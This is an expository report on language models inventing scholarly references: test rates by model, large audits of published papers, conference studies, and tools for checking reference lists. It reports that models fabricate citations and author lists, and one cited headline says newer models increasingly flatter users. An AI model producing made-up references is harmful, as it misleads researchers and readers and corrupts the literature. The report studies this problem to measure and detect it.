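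| Neurons changed | Multiplied by | Titles right | Author lists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.3% | 17.5% |
| Title neurons | 4 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Title neurons | 0 | 82.8% | 20.2% |
| Author neurons | 4 | 70.2% | 8.5% |
| Author neurons | 0 | 69.1% | 23.7% |
| Random neurons | 0 | 59.9% | 15.3% |

Amplifying the title neurons clearly damages titles, but it also ruins author lists, so these neurons may matter for recall in general. The benefit of switching neurons off is much less certain. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Switching off random neurons lowered the score on titles by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for so small a fraction of the model, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons that predict errors differ between subject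 areas, so neurons identified on computer science references may be of little use in medicine.

### How often models invent references

People still quote the high rates of invented references found in early tests. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, but both models are now obsolete. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest recent test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it in full, including an identifier. They counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of four databases, including Google Scholar.

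| Models | Tested | Task | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Cite works on 42 topics | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Cite works on 42 topics | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Recommend papers on 20 computing topics | 19% |
| 26 models released 2023–2026 | April and July 2026 | Supply a missing biomedical reference | 55.4% |
| The five of those released in 2026 | April and July 2026 | Supply a missing biomedical reference | 35.3% |

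The table doesn't show that models stopped improving after GPT-4, because finding a reference for one particular sentence is harder than naming papers on a topic, and the 26 models include some very small ones. Ministral 3B, which has about three billion parameters, invented 98.4% of its references. Among each developer's models, the smallest named the fewest real papers, as one would expect if the task depends on how much a model can store.

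Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of references. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, invented 13.0%, so a model that often declines isn't necessarily more reliable when it answers.

Even references to real papers often contained errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of answers), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of these answers and Sonnet in 28.7%. Sonnet usually got the first author right and made up the other authors. No model got every field of the reference right in more than 54.6% of its answers.

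These rates don't apply to an assistant that looks papers up, because search lets a model copy a reference instead of recalling it. The model can still introduce errors if it fills gaps in a search result from memory, so Topaz and colleagues suggest that the database should supply the whole record. Search also helps with checking references. Chen and colleagues combined OpenAlex with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that could search the web, and the combination agreed with two experts on 93% of 200 verdicts.

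Training models to search may make them invent more references when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2026 DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models with their 2025 predecessors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, and the number of invented references per answer rose in every pair, even where the share of references that were invented did not. The paper's tentative explanation is that developers now reward models for citing what they find, and the models keep citing works when they cannot search.

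The newest language models hardly ever invented references in a study by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University. They collected 50 well-known quirks of language models and ran the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Губайловский described the work in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article from November 2026. The same week, Retraction Watch wrote in a headline that invented references "may be a thing of the past".

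That seems premature given the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues measured only months earlier. But both results may be right. Queen's test included newer models, and a prompt that led a chatbot to invent references in 2023 may be a much easier task than filling a gap in a specialised paper. Many people also use older or smaller models, for which the high rates still hold.

### New titles, familiar names

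Different models seldom invent the same paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) searched for titles produced by a range of models. Only 16.5% of the titles produced by just one model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those produced by two models and 95.6% of those produced by three or more. Asking a second model is therefore a useful check, but it would cast doubt on real papers that only one model named.

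Topaz and colleagues found something similar. Of their 69 passages, 50 had contained an invented reference when published. The models often invented a reference in the same place, but almost never the same one, so they were probably not copying earlier inventions from their training data.

Models repeat themselves much more when they invent people. *The Ghost Couple* (2026), by researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw, found that each family of models has stock names for experts and that certain names tend to appear together. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, lists Elena Vasquez, who is especially common in text from Claude Sonnet 4, along with Marcus Chen, Gemini's Aris Thorne and ChatGPT's Elara Voss. A request for "an expert" contains little detail, so the model keeps producing the most probable name. A request for papers on customer analysis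 is more specific and makes the names of real marketing researchers more likely, as in Niimi's example.

The stock names appear as authors in scholarly databases. On Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI, the researchers found 1,655 records under such names. An automated process had registered them within 60 days, with false publication dates and the names of nonexistent journals. A citation to one of these records would pass a check that only tests whether the DOI works. A stock name alone is weak evidence that a record is fake, however, since some of the names may belong to real researchers.

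### Ordinary tasks

A chatbot can invent references even when an author asks it only to format existing ones. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. According to the Chinese news article *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the two authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also broken the journal's rules by using an AI-generated figure.

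The task requires a lookup, although it looks like simple formatting. A PubMed ID doesn't indicate who wrote the paper or what it is about. The link between the ID and the paper is an arbitrary fact of the kind that Kalai and colleagues describe, so a model without access to PubMed has to guess. One model in the test by Topaz and colleagues made the reverse mistake, giving the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed ID of a paper on orthodontics. The references in the *PNAS* paper were presumably based on real papers, so an invented reference doesn't prove that an author had no source.

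Other authors do rely on chatbots to find their sources. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose author, an American high school student, had used AI to find and understand the literature and had not checked the references. The journal also found signs that somebody had manipulated the peer review.

Polishing a text carries a similar risk. A chatbot that rewrites a paragraph generates every word again, including the citations, and can alter one or add another. Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, regularly uses AI tools to polish his writing. After he submitted a paper, the journal's staff told him that one of its citations led to no source. He was deeply embarrassed and began to search the published literature for other invented citations. According to Fortune (2026), most of the affected papers his group found contained only one or two invented references.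 This fits slips like his better than wholesale fabrication.

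## How many papers cite works that do not exist

Tests of language models are a poor guide to how many non-existent references reach publication, because authors may look up the invented ones and delete them. Researchers therefore have to check the papers themselves. The two largest audits, both from May 2026, differ widely. One put the share of non-existent references in biomedical journal articles at 0.27% in August 2025, and the other found about 0.004% over roughly three years.

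### References that match nothing

The higher figure comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (which covers the social sciences and law), and from a random 10% of recent journal articles in PubMed Central.

The team looked up references by title and left out the 18.2% that had none. A program first searched the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small spelling differences and missing subtitles, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then removed entries for news articles, reports and other non-academic works, and extracted titles again where the first attempt had gone wrong. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched. The team looked for these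 in Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if the site listed the work or if the title appeared in at least three other documents.

Some of the references that still match nothing are to real works, for example articles in small journals that no database covers. But such failures also occurred before ChatGPT, at a fairly steady rate, so the team could subtract them:

non-existent references = references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models)

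Suppose that a server's papers contain 200,000 references in a month, that 0.5% match nothing, and that the share used to be 0.2%. The estimate is 200,000 × 0.3%, or 600 non-existent references. Another 400 are unmatched for ordinary reasons, and the method can't tell which are which. In practice the team used a regression that compares each month with November 2022 and adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite, according to the paper's supplement (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). These are the results for August 2025:

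| Collection | Papers, 2020–2025 | References | Non-existent, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

For PubMed Central, the team must have scaled the monthly number up to the whole archive, because the sample has fewer than 300,000 references a month. The SSRN rate is probably the least certain, because a count of 767 at 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references, far fewer than in the other collections.

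Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 non-existent references in the four collections for all of 2025. They projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve, so part of that total is a forecast. They still consider the total conservative, because their matching rules allow for many errors and the four collections hold only part of the literature.

The main risk in this method is that it also counts the effects of any other change since 2022 as excess. For instance, databases may not yet list the very recent works cited in 2025, whereas they have had time to add those cited in 2022. To check the estimate, students searched the web by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. The share that did not exist roughly matched the estimate. A sample of 100 can easily be off by ten percentage points, but the match makes it unlikely that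 slow indexing explains most of the rise.

The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors had mainly used chatbots to polish their writing, and began to use AI search and research assistants around then. The timing fits this explanation, but it is still a guess.

### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Authors who cite non-existent works tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with papers from the same month and field that had none, allowing for ordinary matching failures. On arXiv, last authors on papers with non-existent references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023. The gap was 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the others. Single authors and small teams also had higher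 rates of non-existent references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission. The social sciences and computer science had the highest rates of any fields.

Non-existent references often name real people. On arXiv, their listed authors were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher working on a similar subject. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. One would expect this if models fill the author field with the most familiar names.

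It is less clear how much these researchers gain, because not every database counts citations to papers that do not exist. The real references in the same papers may matter more, because every database counts them and they also favoured productive and highly cited authors more than the reference lists of similar papers did. Chatbots recommending famous work could explain this, but inexperienced authors may also cite famous work more often without using one.

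Zhao and colleagues find that most of the increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points.

Non-existent references may be concentrated in a small share of papers. An article in the PubMed Central sample has about 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 14 non-existent ones per 100 articles. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, and PubMed Central was probably near the bottom of that range. If only two or three articles in 100 are affected, they average about five to seven non-existent references each. Long review articles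 could account for some of this concentration.

### Through moderation and peer review

arXiv gave the team the reference lists of 30,981 submissions that its moderators had rejected since 2022. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions did not exist, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of all the non-existent references submitted ended up on the site. Moderators don't normally check references. They often judge a submission by its title and abstract, or look at it more closely after a program has flagged something unusual. The 21.2% they stopped were probably in papers that had other faults.

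Peer review removes few non-existent references from the preprints that journals publish. Zhao and colleagues found 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, of which 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025. They could compare 2,241 of these with the published version in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions.

This figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so journals may stop more non-existent references than it suggests. There is some evidence that they do. Naddaf and Quill quote Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, whose checking program several publishers have tried, as saying that it flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Grounded AI benefits if publishers' checks appear worthwhile, and journals reject many bad submissions for other reasons. Still, Shockman's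 result is compatible with the figure, because an editor can stop false references by rejecting the paper but seldom finds them if the paper is otherwise acceptable.

A journal's prestige only weakly predicts what share of its references do not exist. In PubMed Central, the rate of non-existent references was clearly higher in the tenth of journals with the least impact and clearly lower in the top tenth. Among the rest, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

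### Citation-only entries in Google Scholar

Some Google Scholar entries are citation-only, meaning they are based solely on other papers' reference lists, and they can include invented works. Zhao and colleagues counted references that have a citation-only entry but match no publication in any of their sources. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

As a result, an author who searches for a title suggested by a chatbot may find an entry and conclude that the work exists. The entries also make invented citations harder to count. The audit by Zhao and colleagues treats an invented title as real if three documents repeat it, so copying would make the estimate too low.

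No one yet knows how often authors copy invented references. Maxim Topaz, who led the second large audit, said in a statement that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references his team found, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care (HealthDay, 2026).

### The audit in The Lancet

That audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. It covered 2,471,758 papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The team checked only the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed ID, 77% of the 125.6 million in those papers.

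The program retrieved the record for each ID and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. When the two differed, a series of filters removed parsing errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed entries that differed only because they were abbreviated or badly formatted. The program then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining references. The team classed an entry as a reference error if the work appeared in any of them, and as fabricated if it appeared in none.

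The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, about one in 24,000 of the references checked. (Retraction Watch gave the first number as 4,406, apparently a misprint.) Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them, and found that 91% of those it had flagged were fabricated. This suggests that about 3,700 of the 4,046 are fabricated, but the test didn't measure how many non-existent references the program missed.

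The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, distinguishes this share from the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. As in the other audit, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

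According to Retraction Watch, 9% of the affected papers (about 250) had more than two fabricated references, and one had 18 in a list of 30. The papers with more than two must contain between 19% and 37% of all the fabricated references. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. If that is a rate per paper, the longer reference lists of reviews could explain much of the difference. The finding is still worrying, because many doctors read reviews instead of the original studies.

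### Why the two audits disagree

The rate that Zhao and colleagues give for PubMed Central is about 65 times the pooled rate in the *Lancet* letter. Timing explains part of the gap, because the pooled rate includes 2023, when non-existent references were rare. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their figure of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025 means that about 0.013% of references were fabricated. For 2025 as a whole, one paper in 458 was affected, with an average of 1.4 fabricated references in each affected paper, or about 0.008% of all references checked. The 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues give for August 2025 is still 20 to 35 times as high as these rates.

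The team checked only references with a PubMed ID, which could account for the rest. A work that was never published has no PubMed ID, so most invented references should be among the 23% it left out. The table shows what would have to be true of the excluded references for both audits to be right.

| Group | References | Non-existent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a PubMed ID (Topaz and colleagues, late 2025) | 7,730 | 1 | 0.013% |
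| Without one (the remainder) | 2,270 | 26 | 1.1% |
| All (Zhao and colleagues, August 2025) | 10,000 | 27 | 0.27% |

According to Topaz and colleagues, the excluded references are mostly to websites, books and reports. The other audit removed many entries of that kind before calculating its rate. If only half of the excluded references are to academic works, about 2% of that half would have to be non-existent. This is high, but close to the rate on SSRN.

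The table also implies that about one non-existent reference in 27 carries a PubMed ID. Such an ID belongs to another paper or to none. A language model may have made up the number, or a publisher's software may have matched the false entry to a real paper, which a commenter on the Retraction Watch article thinks is the usual explanation. Nobody seems to have published a count of non-existent references with IDs, but someone could fairly easily check how many of the unmatched references from PubMed Central have one. If far more than one in 27 do, the filter can't explain the whole gap.

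Other differences probably contribute. The *Lancet* audit's many filters must have removed some genuinely invented citations, and an invented work may have counted as found if Google Scholar had a citation-only entry for it.

An analysis that did not depend on PubMed IDs also suggests that the *Lancet* figures are too low. For *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill had Grounded AI take a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The company's program scored each publication by how many serious citation faults it had and how much they resembled errors in 20,000 papers that AI had written for comparison. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. The references in 22 were real, and 13 were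 unclear.

That makes at least 1.6% of publications, more than seven times the share in the *Lancet* audit for the same year (0.22%). The *Nature* figure is not far below the increase of at least 2 percentage points that Zhao and colleagues found. The comparison isn't exact, because the *Nature* sample covered all subjects and included books and conference papers. The *Nature* figure may also be too low, because the journalists didn't check a few hundred other publications that the program had rated as less suspicious.

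If the same rate held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them would have at least one invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 140,000. The estimate also depends on five large publishers being typical. Smaller publishers may have fewer resources for checking references, so the true number may be higher.

The *Lancet* letter is therefore good evidence that the number of non-existent references has risen fast, but its rates are best treated as minimums. For PubMed Central, a rate of about 0.27% in August 2025 is more believable. Even at that rate, non-existent references are far rarer than major quotation errors.

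### Conferences and single fields

Several teams have examined computer science conferences, where authors adopted language models early. Sakai and colleagues studied all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They searched for references that mention one of these venues or arXiv and whose titles match nothing in four databases. They then checked the 2,950 papers with such references by hand, stopping at the first non-existent reference in each. They found non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of the 275, 154 were from EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year, and made up 3.7% of its papers.

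*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) confirmed 30 non-existent or partly invented references in 14 computing education papers, with seven in a single paper. The researchers started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 and narrowed them to 464 candidates. None of the confirmed cases came from before 2025. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of such references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

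*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered 2.2 million references from eight conferences on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Sixteen people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references and confirmed 739 as invalid. The rate in 2025 was 80.9% above the average of the previous five years. The rise was much smaller than at the language-processing conferences, partly because the team also counted severe errors in references to real works, which were common before ChatGPT.

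Counts can differ even for one conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report in *Phantom References* that about one NeurIPS 2025 paper in 20 has at least two references that are likely fabricated. They also count references with a real title but a substantially wrong list of authors, and the figure of 53 papers is a minimum.

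| Study | Papers | Year | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL, EMNLP | 2024 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL, EMNLP | 2025 | 2.59% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 2026 | 2.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 2020–2025 | 1.07% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS | 2025 | At least 1.0% |
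| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | 2025 | About 5% with two or more |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | 2025 | At least 0.22% |

The count depends heavily on whether it includes real papers cited with the wrong authors. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. One of the 17 gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credited it to three well-known researchers who had not written it. That paper exists, and a reader can find it from the title. A check based on titles, like that of Zhao and colleagues, would accept all 17.

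Automatic flags are also mostly wrong in these studies. Only 10% of the papers flagged at the language-processing conferences had a non-existent reference, and only 6% of the computing education candidates were confirmed cases. An audit that reports its flags without checking them can be badly misleading. For this reason, İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew a January 2026 finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research led nowhere. The program that read the references from PDFs had joined DOIs to the text after them, treated pieces of tables as references, and extracted nothing from 16 of the surveys.

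When İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. None of them was among the 939 that the first version had flagged. İlter's confidence interval of 0.08–0.25% treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 were in two surveys, so the interval is too narrow. One more such survey in the sample could have made the rate noticeably higher.

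Zhao and colleagues also used PDFs for many arXiv papers, but consistent extraction errors distort their results less because Zhao's team subtracts figures for earlier years, which contain the same errors.

### What caused a particular reference

There is strong evidence that language models caused most of the rise across the literature. Non-existent references became common only after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues also ran a sample of arXiv abstracts through a detector of AI-written text. Subfields with more such text had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers.

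None of these studies can establish how a false reference got into a particular paper. Imaginary works appeared in reference lists long before language models, as Elsevier's phantom article shows. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may also copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI themselves. Errors can also arise after the author has finished. Denny and colleagues found 229 cases in which the publisher's metadata contained a faulty reference but the PDF had the correct one. We also don't know how many of the affected papers came from paper mills.

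The form of an invented reference can suggest whether a language model or a person produced it. Nine of the 13 that İlter found combine parts of real publications, such as a real system's name with invented authors and a different conference. Either a language model or an author working from memory could easily write such an entry. In one survey, the same two invented coauthors appear on two different references, which is harder to explain as human error.

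Authors sometimes explain how a false reference got into their paper. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The title resembled that of his 2021 preprint on tortured phrases, but the entry listed the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A coauthor of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to look for relevant references and had mistakenly added a corrupted suggestion while drafting. The dental journal corrected the entry in March.

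## Checking reference lists before and after publication

The false reference in the dental paper was discovered because Google Scholar happened to notify the researcher it named. Looking up every reference before publication would be more reliable, but reviewers seldom do it. Of 30 reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a false one. Programs can now check references, and some conferences and journals punish authors when false ones are found. But the programs make many mistakes, so it matters a lot how conferences and journals handle a warning before they impose a penalty.

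### From a PDF to a verdict

To check a paper's references, a program first extracts the reference list, usually from a PDF. A PDF stores the position of each character on the page, but often not where one reference ends and the next begins. The program has to find the list, skip page numbers and rejoin entries that run onto another page. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that checks a paper in about seven seconds on a laptop. Extraction takes six of those seconds.

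When extraction fails, real references can look invented, as happened in the audit that İlter withdrew. Of the 154 links the program reported as broken, 116 were DOIs run together with the text that followed, and 33 were DOIs cut short.

The program then splits each entry into authors, title, year and journal. Citation styles put these fields in different orders, and authors leave some of them out. If the program mistakes the journal's name for part of the title, its search will probably fail. Accents also cause errors. Denny and colleagues found a publisher's record in which the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar", so a program comparing surnames would not match the two. Xu's team has a language model split an entry again if the first attempt finds no match.

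Most programs then search for each reference by title, because authors abbreviate names and journals but usually give titles in full. No database holds everything, so many programs query several. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a web tool that queries Crossref for the three closest records and searches Semantic Scholar if there are none. If the best match is poor, the tool searches both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Crossref may lack preprints, older works and regional journals. OpenAlex covers more, but the quality of its records varies.

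Some real works are in none of these databases. İlter examined 326 references that the automatic search had not settled. Only 13 were fabricated, while 19 were real publications missing from the databases and 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material. A title search can also miss a real work if the citation translates its title. It would not match *Sleep and Shift Work*, for example, to a German book listed as *Schlaf und Schichtarbeit*.

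A search can also fail because a server is busy or refuses automated queries, as the computer science bibliography DBLP did during İlter's audit. İlter keeps "not found" separate from "not checked" because treating every unanswered query as a missing work would lead to false accusations against authors whose references are sound.

### Scoring a match

The program now compares the cited title with the closest title it found. The usual measure counts edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character:

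similarity = 1 − (fewest edits that turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

Sakai's and Xu's teams treat two titles as a match if their similarity is at least about 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. İlter's threshold is 0.85, which would match "Large language models in medicine: a survey" with "Large language models in education: a survey", because six edits in 44 characters give a similarity of 0.86. To prevent this, İlter also requires every longer word in the cited title to closely match a word in the record's title.

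Real works can fall far below the threshold. A 2020 machine learning paper is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", but the "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer review website, gave the title as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The similarity between the two titles is about 0.57. Xu and colleagues found the wrong title in 16 papers. This is probably the case that *sciwrite-lint* describes as a fabricated citation in 16 independent papers. If so, the cited paper exists and only its title is wrong.

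Comparing titles alone misses references that attach a real title to the wrong authors, so some programs score other fields too. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes one that gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. CheckIfExist starts from the title's score and subtracts half of whatever the author score lacks:

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

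The table applies these rules to two references to the same paper, which has six authors. Both give the correct title and journal. One lists three people who did not write the paper, while the other is accurate but lists only the first author and "et al." The author score is the share of the six authors listed in the reference.

| Scoring rule | Wrong authors | First author and "et al." |
|---|---|---|
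| Title only | 100 | 100 |
| Title 60%, authors 25%, journal 15% | 75 | 79 |
| Title minus half the missing author score | 50 | 58 |

Title matching accepts both entries. The other rules give the invented authors a low score, but the sound entry scores only slightly better unless the program allows for "et al." CheckIfExist also deducts up to 20 points for an author mismatch, which could push both entries below its cut-off of 50.

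Invented references often get middling similarity scores when compared with real works. In İlter's study, eight of the 13 fabricated references were partial matches, with similarities between 50% and 85%, because their titles resembled those of real works. Only five of the 49 references that the first pass listed as the most likely fabrications were fabricated. Identifiers weren't conclusive either, since two of the 13 had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted.

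Chatbots were poor at identifying invalid references in one test. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models were right 38% of the time on average. The best score was 56%, from a model that called nearly everything invalid. The team ran web search through an outside service, which may not have worked properly. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAlex combined with a small model that had web search, and this agreed with experts far more often. Access to good records therefore probably matters more than the choice of model.

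A person should examine the cases that remain. A failed search shows only that nobody has found the work, but a person can often show that it isn't where the reference says it is. Denny and colleagues checked an entry that gave pages 974–980 of a conference volume, and no paper in that volume starts on page 974. Retraction Watch reported that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, checked the journal issues cited in two references that a colleague couldn't locate and found completely different articles there.

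Sixteen people in Xu's team took a month to review 2,530 flagged references, with at least two independent checks of each. More than half (1,301) were sound academic references, and another 490 were websites, software and other non-academic sources.

### Five tools and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on three documents whose references they had verified by hand. Of the 104 references, 33 were problematic. Some pointed to works that nobody could find, and others had a wrong title, author, venue or DOI. The last column below is calculated for a more ordinary set of papers, in which 0.39% of references do not exist.

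| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right | Flags right at a base rate of 0.39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 0.8% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 0.8% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 0.9% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 0.4% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 0.7% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged about half of the sound ones. The base rate of 0.39% is the estimate by Zhao and colleagues for arXiv in August 2025. Among 10,000 references, 39 would not exist. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, the result would be:

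- true flags: 39 × 32/33 ≈ 38
- false flags: 9,961 × 36/71 ≈ 5,051
- share of flags that are right: 38 ÷ (38 + 5,051) ≈ 0.7%

If each paper had 50 references, those 10,000 references would come from 200 papers. An editor would get about 25 warnings per paper, and more than 99% of them would be wrong.

HalRef did no better than chance, flagging 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones.

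### Why the false alarms may be overstated

Three documents are a small and unusual sample. Badalova and Mayr chose them because they contained hallucinated citations. One document accounted for 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problems. Authors who cite works that don't exist may also format their sound references carelessly. A program that misreads one PDF may get dozens of its references wrong, so errors cluster. The 71 sound references are therefore much weaker evidence than 71 references from 71 different papers would be.

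Some tools were also used outside their intended field. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the format of ACL, the language-processing conference, and HalluCiteChecker searches only ACL's archive, arXiv and DBLP by default. Some of the flags may have concerned only a work's year or venue, not whether it exists.

The system that Xu and colleagues built had a far lower false positive rate. Of 2.2 million references, it flagged 1,791 (0.08%) that were sound or non-academic. It checks only titles and runs a general web search before flagging a reference, and the team filtered out extraction errors before counting. The table shows how much the false positive rate matters if a tool catches 38 of the 39 non-existent references in 10,000.

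| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5,051 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 498 | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 28% |
| 0.08% | 8 | 83% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because a system that accepts nearly everything may also accept more false references. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that their system had accepted and found nothing wrong. But finding no errors in a sample of 400 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 missed cases among 2.2 million references, compared with the 739 that the team confirmed.

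A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of non-existent references, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and makes its mistakes independently of RefChecker. It would keep 34 of RefChecker's 38 true flags and about 253 of its 5,051 false ones, raising the share of flags that are right from 0.7% to 12%. A third check with the same error rates would raise that share to about 71%, leaving 31 true flags and 13 false ones. The three checks together would miss eight of the 39 non-existent references.

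It is hard to get independent checks from the existing tools, because four of the five query Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and each of the four is likely to flag a book missing from all three databases. Even if RefChecker and Hallucinator made independent mistakes, only 1.6% of the references that both flagged would be non-existent. A more useful second check would fail for different reasons. It could read the authors' source file instead of the PDF, or a person could open the journal issue.

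### Rejections and bans

According to ACL, the organisers of its 2026 conference used an automated system to flag possible problems in the final versions of accepted papers, and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed which references did not exist. The organisers rejected more than 100 of these papers, whether a person or a language model had written the false entries. ACL later decided that the rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

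Given the error rates above, confirming every flag by hand was essential. ACL doesn't name the system it used, but one of the four programme chairs, David Jurgens, wrote HalRef, so the organisers at least had access to a tool designed for their own paper format.

The AI conference ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. The NeurIPS board seemed unsure what to do about the affected papers it had accepted in 2025, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

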